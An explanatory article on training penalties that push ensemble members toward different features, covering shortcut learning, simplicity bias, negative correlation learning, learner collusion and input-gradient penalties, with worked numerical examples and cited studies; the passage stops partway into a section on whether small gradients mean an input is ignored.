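# Input-gradient orthogonality and other training penalties that make ensemble members use different features

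## Why retraining a model usually finds the same feature

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. People usually build ensembles because averaging the members' predictions cancels some of their errors if they make different mistakes. The easiest way to get several members is to train one network several times, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. But the members of such a random-restart ensemble often rely on the same thing in the input. Diversity penalties are meant to prevent this by adding terms to the training objective that penalize members for resembling one another. One kind pushes the members' input gradients towards right angles. A model's input gradient shows which small changes to the input would move its output most.

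Similarity between ensemble members matters most when they share a mistake. Suppose a network must identify the birds in a set of animal photographs, and nearly every bird in the training set has blue sky behind it while hardly any other animals do. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example. The network can get its training labels right by using either the animal's shape or the color blue. Both are features, loosely defined as patterns in the input that predict the label.

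A network that looks for blue also passes the standard test, which uses photographs held back at random from the same collection. These are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data, so the birds in them also have sky behind them. The network fails on a sparrow on a pavement, which is out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data drawn from a different distribution than the training set. Blue sky is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects real cases. One classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that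 with how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example, training a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, number of white pixels, or location. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish these rules, but tests on images with the objects moved showed that the network had learned location.

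This situation is generally called underspecification, meaning that several different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish it from failures where the shortcut really is the better predictor on the training distribution. In their example, doctors had drawn in surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have lost useful information. Diversity penalties suit the underspecified case better because, if shape alone identifies the birds, a member that relies on shape loses no accuracy.

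### Simplicity bias and the digit on the photograph

The usual explanation for why ten retrained networks would all settle on the sky is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others that predict equally well. Underspecification explains only why a network could settle on the sky.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. Two coordinates can both predict the label perfectly and still differ in simplicity. If all positive examples lie above zero on a coordinate and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the coordinate (a "5-slab"), the boundary needs four pieces.

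Their best-known experiment uses images that stack a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. There are 50,000 training images, and either half of an image is enough, or nearly enough, to give the label. To find out which half a trained network uses, they randomised one half at a time to remove its connection with the label, then measured the network's AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and about 0.5 for guessing.

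They did this with four standard image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were randomised, but stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were randomised. The networks had made no use of the cars and trucks, even though GoogLeNet reaches 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

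The difference in accuracy between 95.4% and 100% probably doesn't explain the networks' preference, because Shah and colleagues found that networks can also prefer a simple feature that is less accurate. In their synthetic data, the simple coordinate was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while 7-slab coordinates could give 100%. Fully connected networks still reached only about 95% on test data, and fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomised. A search over 180 settings of the training procedure didn't change this. The same networks reached 100% once the simple coordinate was removed.

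They also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, and the proof gives some idea of the mechanism. The inputs have *d* coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is 0 for one class and, for the other, +1 or −1 with equal chance. The rest are noise. Every example pushes the weight on the first coordinate in the same direction, so that weight grows steadily. The weight on the second coordinate starts near zero, and while it is there, the pushes from examples where that coordinate is +1 nearly cancel those from examples where it is −1. After about 4/η steps, where η is the step size, the first coordinate alone classifies nearly everything, and the hinge loss, which the proof uses, is close to zero. Each hidden unit's weight on the first coordinate is then about 2/√*k*, for *k* hidden units, while its weight on the second is at most of order 1/(√(*dk*)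 log *d*), smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations had to use semi-synthetic data, such as the digit-and-photograph images, because "feature" has no general definition. Their rigorous treatment covers networks with one hidden layer. Nobody can list all the features in a real photograph and rank them by simplicity, so the claim that real shortcuts are simple remains a hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues call it.

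### The remedies that did not help

Shah and colleagues tried the obvious fixes, though not all of them on the same data.

Using larger models made no difference. All four image networks above are far bigger than the task needs, and on synthetic data a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on the one simple coordinate even when the input also contained 249 complex ones.

The ensemble tests used only synthetic data. On data with one simple, noisy coordinate that allowed 75% accuracy and many noiseless 7-slab coordinates, ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 independently trained networks all stayed at 75%. Every member had learned the noisy coordinate, so they all got the same examples wrong and averaging their predictions did not correct the errors.

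Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. On the digit-and-photograph images, it raised accuracy under attack from about zero to 98% or more, but according to Shah and colleagues the networks still ignored the photographs. Read literally, the supporting table contradicts this, since it lists accuracies of about 50% under "CIFAR10-randomized", which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The heading should probably refer to randomised digits instead, because the ordinary networks in the same table also get about 50%, and elsewhere in the paper randomising the photographs does not lower the accuracy of such networks.

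One intervention that helped somewhat was to start training from a network that already relied on 7-slab coordinates. The finished network kept part of that reliance. But producing that starting network required training on data without the simple coordinate, which means knowing which coordinate to remove.

Retraining can find different features when several are about equally simple. When Shah and colleagues gave the networks many 5-slab coordinates of equal simplicity, different random starts led to different coordinates. Single networks scored about 75%, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved on that by roughly 15 and 20%. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that production-grade pipelines identical except for the random seed can return models that encode different shortcuts. Restarts find the same feature every time if it is clearly the simplest. Even when the feature varies between restarts,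 it is one of the simple ones, and the more complex features stay unused.

### Reading a model's input gradient

A penalty that pushes members towards different features requires a measure of which feature each member is using. One candidate is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input.

Suppose a bird detector has two inputs on comparable scales, the blueness of the background *b* and a score *s* for how birdlike the shape is, and its output is *f*(*b*, *s*) = 4*b* + *s*². The derivatives with respect to *b* and *s* are 4 and 2*s*, so the gradient is (4, 2*s*). For a photograph with *s* = 0.1, the gradient is (4, 0.2). A small increase in blueness then changes the output twenty times as much as an equal increase in birdlikeness, and one would say that the model is using the background for this photograph. At *s* = 3 the gradient is (4,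 6), and shape has the larger effect, so the same model can depend on different inputs at different points. For a real image, the gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and large entries in the sky suggest that the model is using the sky.

Teney and colleagues explain why gradients matter for new data. Near a training point, a model's output is approximately its output at that point plus the gradient times the change in input. Training fixes the output at that point, since all members must get the label right, but leaves the gradient largely free. Two members that agree on every training photograph but have different gradients will therefore differ more in their outputs as photographs become less like the training ones.

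An input gradient can be almost zero for a feature the model relies on, because it measures only the effect of small changes around one input. For example, a detector that uses only blueness and switches sharply from "no bird" to "bird" at a blueness of 0.5 has a gradient of almost zero at a blueness of 0.9.

### Why the data cannot pick the right feature

These penalties use only the original training data. Nobody adds photographs or marks the sky as a shortcut, and the training set has no examples in which shape and sky indicate different labels, or too few to matter.

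Under that constraint, no training procedure can identify shape as the right feature. If shape and sky both predict the label perfectly, the photographs would be the same if the task were "find the blue backgrounds". Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that tasks are not inherent to data, because humans define them.

Even when neither feature matches the label perfectly, the training data may not show which one is stable. Suppose the photographs come in equal numbers from two nature reserves. Shape matches the label 85% of the time in both, while background matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, and within each reserve the two features err independently. In the pooled photographs, both features match the label 72.25% of the time, only shape 12.75%, only background 12.75%, and neither 2.25%. If background were the stable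 feature and shape the one that varied, these percentages would be identical. A record of which reserve each photograph came from would show which feature's reliability stays constant, but the pooled data contain no such record. *ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning stable features from pooled data, contains a general proof that for any such mixture, another process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels with the stable and spurious features exchanged.

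A diversity penalty can widen the set of candidate models, but someone still has to choose among them using information from elsewhere. Teney and colleagues, who test their method on collages of four image parts, train on ordinary data and leave the choice to a separate step, which might use a small OOD validation set, edited counterfactual examples or an expert's inspection of the models. A held-out set from the training distribution won't work, because a model that relies on the sky scores as well on it as one that relies on shape. They call their set of models a collection rather than an ensemble because they aim to find one good member, and averaging is optional.

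This arrangement can work with little extra information. A few dozen photographs of birds on the ground might be enough to choose between trained models, though far too few to train one. But the set has to contain the right model. Teney and colleagues argue that because ordinary training finds the simplest solution, any set that departs from it must include more complex ones. That seems right, but a photograph contains many complex patterns besides the bird's shape, and the penalty does not favour shape over the others.

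Designers can apply penalties in four places. A penalty on predictions discourages members from giving the same answers. A penalty on input gradients discourages them from responding to the same small changes in the input. A penalty on representations reduces the statistical dependence between members' internal activations. The fourth option is to train members one after another and prevent each from using the features that earlier members found. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) does this on the digit-and-photograph images by projecting the network's weights.

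## Penalties on agreeing predictions: negative correlation learning

The most direct way to make ensemble members differ is to penalize them for giving the same output on the same training example. The theory is clearest for regression, where a model predicts a number, because an exact identity links the members' disagreement to the error of their average prediction. This identity comes from *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994).

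Call the predictions of the *M* members for one input *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, their mean *f̄*, and the target *y*. Each member's error has two parts: *f*ᵢ − *y* = (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*). Squaring this gives (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² + (*f̄* − *y*)² + 2(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*f̄* − *y*). Averaging over the members removes the last term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

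(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The ensemble's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's term for the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean.

Suppose the target is 1.0 and three members predict 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09, with an average of 0.1167. The mean prediction is 0.9, and the members' squared distances from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, with an average of 0.1067. The difference between the two averages is 0.01, which is the squared error of the mean prediction.

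Since ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble is never worse than its members are on average. But it can fail to beat its best member. In this example, the member that predicts 0.9 does exactly as well as the ensemble. Ambiguity doesn't depend on the target, so one can measure it on unlabelled data.

Extra spread reduces the ensemble's error only when it raises the ambiguity by more than it raises the average member error. If the three members predict 0.1, 0.9 and 1.7 instead, the ambiguity quadruples to 0.4267, but the average member error rises to 0.4367, so the ensemble's error is still 0.01.

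The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained members. In 1996 Ueda and Nakano described the error to expect over many training runs. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, give their result in this form:

expected squared error = bias + (1/*M*) × average variance + (1 − 1/*M*) × average covariance

The bias is the squared distance between the target and the ensemble's expected prediction. The variance is how much one member's prediction changes from run to run, and the covariance is how much two members' predictions vary together across runs. With ten members of variance 1, the weighted variance and covariance terms add up to 0.1 if the covariance is zero, 0.55 if it is 0.5, and 1 if the members are identical.

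This also shows that random restarts can't fix mistakes that all members share. Wood and colleagues allow the randomness to come from the initial weights instead of the data. The members of a random-restart ensemble are then independent, so their covariance is zero and the variance term shrinks as the ensemble grows. But if every restart produces a network that relies on blue sky, the mistakes they share are part of the bias, which stays the same.

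### The loss and the limit on its strength

Negative correlation learning (NCL), which Liu and Yao proposed in 1999, trains all the members at the same time. On each training example, member *i* minimizes

½(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² + λ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) × the sum of (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*) over the other members

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because all the deviations sum to zero, the sum over the other members is −(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*), so *p*ᵢ is just −(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)². The further a member is from the mean, the lower this term.

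A training step computes every member's prediction, averages them, and then sends each member its own error signal. Liu and Yao treat the mean and the other predictions as constants when they differentiate, which gives the signal

(*f*ᵢ − *y*) − λ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

For the predictions 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, the signals at λ = 0 are −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. Gradient descent moves each prediction in the opposite direction to its signal, so each one moves towards the target of 1.0, as in independent training. At λ = 0.5 the signals are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, so the outer two members move towards the target more slowly. At λ = 1 all three signals are −0.1, which is the error of the mean. Training pushes the third member up from 1.3, even though it is already too high, because the average is too low.

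The mean isn't really a constant, since it includes *f*ᵢ. If one lets it vary, the penalty's part of the signal is multiplied by 2(1 − 1/*M*) but otherwise keeps its form. Brown and Wyatt dropped this assumption in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* (2003) and showed that NCL exploits the ambiguity decomposition. In fact Liu and Yao's signal is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a single loss for the whole ensemble, the average member error minus λ times the ambiguity. Substituting the decomposition turns this into

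ensemble error + (1 − λ) × ambiguity

So for any λ below 1, the total loss still rises with ambiguity, and NCL only weakens the pressure that independent training puts on members to agree.

When λ exceeds 1, the sign flips and training can diverge. Brown, Wyatt, Harris and Yao (2005) showed that λ must stay below *M*/(*M* − 1) for an ensemble of *M* members. If one member's prediction rises slightly while the others stay fixed, the mean rises by 1/*M* as much, so that member's signal changes by 1 − λ(1 − 1/*M*) times the increase. When this factor is negative, training pushes a member that moves away from its optimum further away. The factor is positive only for λ below 2 with two members, 1.5 with three and about 1.11 with ten.

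That limit is too high because it applies only when one member moves alone. With three members and λ = 1.2, the predictions 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 give a total loss of 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.1067, or about −0.011. Spreading them to 0.1, 0.9 and 1.7 gives about −0.075, and spreading them further lowers the loss without end. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) prove in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that the same happens above λ = 1 for essentially any loss that can itself grow without bound, including the usual classification loss.

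### Why classification is different

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class and is trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. An ensemble of classifiers usually averages its members' probabilities. Wood and colleagues point out that people often wrongly cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, though it holds only for squared error and a plain average.

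For averaged probabilities, the ensemble's cross-entropy is still never worse than the members' average, but the gain depends on which class is correct. Suppose two bird detectors give "bird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which average to 0.7. If the photograph shows a bird, the members' average loss is 0.399 and the ensemble's is 0.357, a gain of 0.043. If it doesn't, the losses are 1.498 and 1.204, a gain of 0.294. The predictions are the same, so no measure of disagreement that ignores the labels can equal the gain in both cases.

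Wood and colleagues show that the simple form holds again if the rule for combining predictions matches the loss. The matching rule picks the prediction that minimizes the average loss measured from it to the members. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy it is the normalized geometric mean, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the *M*-th root, and rescales the results to sum to one across classes. This is equivalent to averaging the networks' scores before converting them to probabilities. With this rule, the two bird detectors combine to 0.75 for "bird", and the gain over the average member is 0.112 whichever label is correct.

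When the loss only counts right and wrong answers, the same amount of disagreement can help or hurt an ensemble. Suppose three members vote on whether each of three photographs shows a bird. If each member is wrong on a different photograph, each is right on two of the three and the majority is always right. If each member is right on a different photograph, each is right on only one and the majority is always wrong. In both cases, exactly one member dissents on every photograph. Wood and colleagues prove that for this kind of loss, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's must depend on the labels, whatever the combination rule.

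Before this theory existed, researchers invented measures of diversity and checked whether they correlated with accuracy. Many of these measures compare members in pairs, for example by counting how often two members give different answers, and then average over all pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested how well several such measures, and some that don't work in pairs, correlate with ensemble error. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of the study, no measure was more successful than any other. The voting example suggests why we should not expect much from these measures, at least those that ignore the labels.

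The unified theory shows that, for a family of losses that includes squared error, cross-entropy and the Poisson loss for counts, the expected loss equals unavoidable noise, plus the members' average bias, plus their average variance, minus a diversity term that doesn't depend on the labels. More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and usually they don't. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units was much more diverse than one of networks with 100 hidden units, but the larger networks had lower bias and variance, and their ensemble did better. Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be managed as a trade-off, not maximized.

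### Offsets that cancel

At λ = 1 the total loss is the ensemble's error, so the members are trained as if they were parts of one large network. This is called joint training. Jeffares and colleagues found that it works badly, even though it directly minimizes the error one cares about. They compared it with independent training for eight network architectures on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and independent training did better for all eight. Five copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. For five copies of the small network SqueezeNet, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%.

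They attribute this to an effect they call learner collusion, in which members add offsets to their predictions that cancel in the average. If two members both predict 0.9 for a target of 1.0, their ambiguity is zero and the ensemble's error is 0.01. If one member then adds 2 to its prediction and the other subtracts 2, they predict 2.9 and −1.1. The mean and the ensemble's error stay the same, but the average member error rises from 0.01 to 4.01 and the ambiguity from 0 to 4.

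| λ | Loss with both at 0.9 | Loss at 2.9 and −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When λ is below 1, the offsets increase the loss. At λ = 1 they don't affect it, and since every member gets the same error signal, training doesn't bring the members back together once they have drifted apart. The two members look extremely diverse, although neither has learned anything the other hasn't.

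If the offsets were the same for every input, they would also cancel on new data and do no harm unless someone removed a member. But a network's offset can vary with the input, and training makes the offsets cancel only on the training examples. On a new input, the two members might output 2.6 and −1.2, giving a mean of 0.7.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion in small networks on four tabular regression datasets, raising λ from 0 to 1. Ambiguity on test data stayed low for most values of λ, then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, typically removed around half of the ambiguity at λ = 1. Removing a random 20% to 60% of the members at test time raised the error sharply near λ = 1 but had little effect elsewhere, as expected if the members' offsets cancel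 each other out. On one dataset, however, the test error barely changed despite the inflated ambiguity, and they suspect this is because a single input variable held nearly all the useful information.

The rise may be sudden because the members' training targets shift much faster as λ approaches 1. For squared error, they show that training at strength λ is equivalent to training each member independently towards a shifted target, *y* − α(*f̄* − *y*), where λ = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². At λ = 0.75, α is 1, but at λ = 0.99 it is 9. In the second case, if the ensemble predicts 0.9 for a target of 1.0, every member trains towards 1.9.

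λ = 1 also gave the worst test accuracy in the classification experiments, and the collusion typically appeared only when λ was close to 1. Keeping λ well below 1 therefore avoids most of this problem.

### Rewarding disagreement in large networks

Moderate penalties have a different problem. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members, while rewarding or penalizing disagreement to different degrees. They measured disagreement in four ways. One measure, from their 2022 workshop paper, is the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, which generalizes ambiguity to any convex loss.

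The results depended on network size. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks (ResNet-8 and LeNet). Among 134 ensembles of large networks such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. Penalizing disagreement instead left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

On ImageNet, with three ResNet-18 members and the loss-difference measure, accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% at λ = 0.5 and 70.16% at λ = 0.9. Accuracy fell by less than it did with joint training in the experiments of Jeffares and colleagues, but there is no sign of a benefit.

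Abe and colleagues argue that rewarding disagreement mostly harms large networks because most of their predictions are confident and correct. Suppose three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's loss is about 0.01. They can't disagree much more unless at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.83 and the loss rises to 0.19. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but here no member can go above 1 to offset the drop. Small networks make more uncertain or mistaken predictions, which disagreement can help correct.

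Abe and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they checked how an ordinary ensemble did on the test images where the reward had raised disagreement most. It mostly got them right, so the reward was not singling out mistakes. Second, the explanation predicts that large networks can benefit from the reward in regression, and they found that this was true. Third, the reward did less harm when they trained classifiers with a loss that discourages extreme confidence. I find the explanation fairly convincing as an account of why accuracy falls, but it explains less well why penalizing disagreement sometimes helps, for which they offer only a hypothesis.

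They also tested whether it helps to pick diverse members from a pool of already trained networks, since this doesn't make any individual network worse. When the four networks in an ensemble were about equally good, mixing architectures helped slightly. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the best individual networks, which made nearly identical predictions. This held on the ordinary test sets and on shifted ones, such as ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions like blur and noise.

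These results count against rewarding disagreement as a way to raise an ensemble's average accuracy. They count for less if the aim is to get one member that uses the bird's shape, since the average then doesn't matter. The shifted test sets also weren't designed to break a particular shortcut, and Abe and colleagues studied only penalties on predictions, not on gradients or features.

### What the penalty leaves free

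A more basic problem is that prediction penalties can't favor members that use different features once every member fits the training photographs exactly. Every *f*ᵢ then equals *y*, and so does the mean, so the NCL signal (*f*ᵢ − *y*) − λ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) is zero for every λ. Two sky detectors reach a total loss of zero, the lowest possible value for λ up to 1, and so do a sky detector and a shape detector. The predictions of these two pairs differ only on photographs outside the training set, so the penalty can't distinguish them.

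A penalty strong enough to force disagreement on the training photographs doesn't help much. Sky and shape indicate the same label in those photographs, so if two members give different answers to "is this a bird?", one of them must be wrong. The second member can therefore satisfy the penalty by misclassifying some photographs while still relying on the sky.

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, demonstrated this on two-dimensional datasets with large gaps between the groups of points. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every training point and disagree everywhere else. They trained pairs of small networks with NCL. At low λ the two decision boundaries were identical, and from λ = 2 upwards one of the networks did no better than chance. To get anything in between, they had to search for the highest λ at which both networks were still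 at least 90% accurate on the training set. Even then, NCL shifted the boundaries only within the training data, not in the gaps, and reduced accuracy somewhat.

They also trained on the half of each of five tabular datasets closest to the origin and tested on points further out. NCL had a slightly higher AUC than random restarts on two datasets (0.94 against 0.92, and 0.90 against 0.87), a slightly lower one on two, and the same on the fifth. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. Ross and colleagues propose penalizing aligned input gradients instead, which did change the boundaries in the gaps.

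Another remedy is to apply the penalty on predictions at inputs outside the training set. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, DENN. It first trains one reference model *g* in the ordinary way. Each member then fits the training data with an added penalty of λ exp(−‖*f*ᵢ − *g*‖²/2δ²), computed at copies of the training inputs with added noise. The penalty is λ where the member agrees with the reference model, about 0.61λ where they differ by δ, and about 0.01λ where they differ by 3δ. The loss uses no labels for the noisy copies, so members can disagree there without giving a wrong answer on a training example.

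The method then depends on which extra inputs are used. For reinforcement learning, Danesh and colleagues take them from a simulator with randomized physical parameters, so they at least resemble conditions a robot might meet. By contrast, adding noise to a photograph of a bird against a blue sky leaves both the bird and the sky visible, and two models that rely on the sky can disagree about the noisy image as easily as one that relies on the sky and one that relies on the bird's shape. Rewarding disagreement on such images therefore need not make the models use different features.

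## Gradient constraints that use human annotations: "right for the right reasons"

A sky detector and a shape detector can give the same output on every training photograph but have different input gradients, so a penalty on gradients can distinguish them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses such a penalty to train a single model when a person can identify the inputs it should not use.

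The person's marks form a table *A* of zeros and ones, with a row for each training example and a column for each input. The entry *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if input *j* should be irrelevant to the label of example *n*. For the birds, someone would mark the sky pixels in each photograph. The model gives example *n* a probability *ŷ*ₙₖ of belonging to class *k*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimizes

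−Σ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ *θ*ᵢ²

The left term is cross-entropy, summed over examples and classes, which pushes the model towards right answers. The middle term takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input, keeps only the marked entries, and squares them. Ross and colleagues call this the "right reasons" term. The right term is the usual penalty on large weights *θ*ᵢ.

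The logarithm matters because a confident classifier's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input. Suppose a bird detector gives a photograph a "bird" probability *p* of 0.98, and its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by 4 per unit of blueness. The probability rises by only 0.08 per unit, which gives a squared penalty of about 0.006. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of the log-odds, or −3.84 here, and its square is about 14.7. So the log penalty still works on photographs far from the decision boundary, although it vanishes when *p* is exactly 0.5. Ross and colleagues report that the log version performed best in practice.

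The method in "Right for the Right Reasons" shrinks gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It also keeps the inputs marked as irrelevant instead of deleting them from the data, because the marks may be imprecise.

λ₁ is hard to set because validation data that contain the same shortcut can't guide the choice. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient term are about equal in size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the cross-entropy and left the model's predictions no better than chance.

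### Datasets with a known shortcut

The experiments used small fully connected networks on datasets in which at least two rules could separate the classes. The simplest dataset, Toy Color, contains 5 × 5 pixel images in four colors. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither condition holds. Networks learned the corner rule at every random restart. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, made them learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

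For a second dataset, Ross and colleagues joined four flower measurements to 30 breast tumor measurements, so that the flower species matched the tumor class. Networks trained without annotations averaged 92% test accuracy, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test set. Networks trained with those measurements marked as irrelevant were almost equally accurate with and without them.

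Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4 pixel gray square to a random corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With a gradient constraint on the annotated squares, the network scored 96% on the test images, the same as on plain MNIST.

These results show that the penalty can overcome simplicity bias with little loss of accuracy when a person knows the shortcut and can mark where it is.

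### Find another explanation

When no human annotations are available, Ross and colleagues use the gradients of earlier models to choose which inputs to penalize. Their procedure, "find another explanation", starts with an ordinary model trained without annotations. For each training example, they mark the inputs whose gradient magnitude is at least a fraction *c* of the largest. They often used *c* = 0.67, which tended to mark 2–5% of the gradient components. They then train a second model from scratch, penalizing its gradients on the marked inputs, add its own large-gradient inputs to the marks, and train a third. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the gradients stop shifting to new inputs. An expert then inspects the models and chooses among them.

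On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as one would expect with no rule left to use. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without decoys. On the flower and tumor data, later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first.

Ross and colleagues used the number of models found before accuracy fell as a rough measure of the dataset's redundancy, meaning the number of different ways to predict the label. This works for Toy Color, where the answer is two. It is less reliable for photographs, because each round marks pixels rather than features. If sky fills half the picture and each round marks 5% of the picture, ten models in a row could use different patches of the same sky. The count also depends on *c* and λ₁. On Toy Color, Ross and colleagues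 raised λ₁ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the third model, and they warn that its low accuracy may be partly due to the large penalty. On Decoy MNIST, the last model began to use the gray squares again in some images, although earlier rounds should have marked them.

### A mask and an orthogonality penalty on two inputs

An ensemble can also be trained without human annotations by training its members together and penalizing them whenever their input gradients line up. Ross and colleagues do this in their later work on local independence training (LIT). Their penalty uses the squared cosine similarity between two members' input gradients, which is 0 when the gradients are orthogonal and 1 when they lie along the same line. Unlike an annotation mask, which stays fixed during training, this penalty depends on the other members' gradients, which change at every step.

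The table uses a detector with two inputs, background blueness *b* and birdlike shape *s*. It compares the penalty from a mask on *b* with the orthogonality penalty for several pairs of members, at a single photograph. For simplicity, the mask applies to the gradient of each member's output, and the mask penalty is the sum over the two members.

| Gradients of the two members, as (*b*, *s*) | Mask on *b* | Squared cosine similarity |
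|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0): both use the background | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, 1): both use shape | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1): one uses each | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1): both use both | 2 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0): both use the background weakly | 0.0002 | 1 |

The mask forbids any response to blueness and allows any response to shape, so both members can be good shape detectors. The orthogonality penalty forbids that outcome. It doesn't favor shape over blueness, and it allows two members that each respond to both inputs, as long as their responses to blueness have opposite signs.

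The last row shows that a model can reduce the mask penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, including shape. Shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce the squared-cosine penalty, which ignores their length.

The marks in "find another explanation" also differ from a human mask because they depend on what the earlier model used on each photograph. The detector from the first section, 4*b* + *s*², has gradient (4, 2*s*). At *s* = 0.1 the gradient is (4, 0.2), so with *c* = 0.67 the procedure marks only the background. At *s* = 4 the gradient is (4, 8), so it marks only shape, which pushes the next model towards the background on that photograph. At *s* = 2 it marks both, whereas an orthogonality penalty against the same detector would still allow a gradient proportional to (1, −1) without penalty.

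### Does a small gradient mean the model ignores the input?

The experiments above suggest that it does, but they used small networks and shortcuts confined to known inputs. Color is harder to mark than a gray square, because every pixel of a colored digit carries both color and shape. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) gave each digit class its own color in training and inverted the colors for testing. An ordinary network and one trained with the 2017 gradient penalty each classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly.

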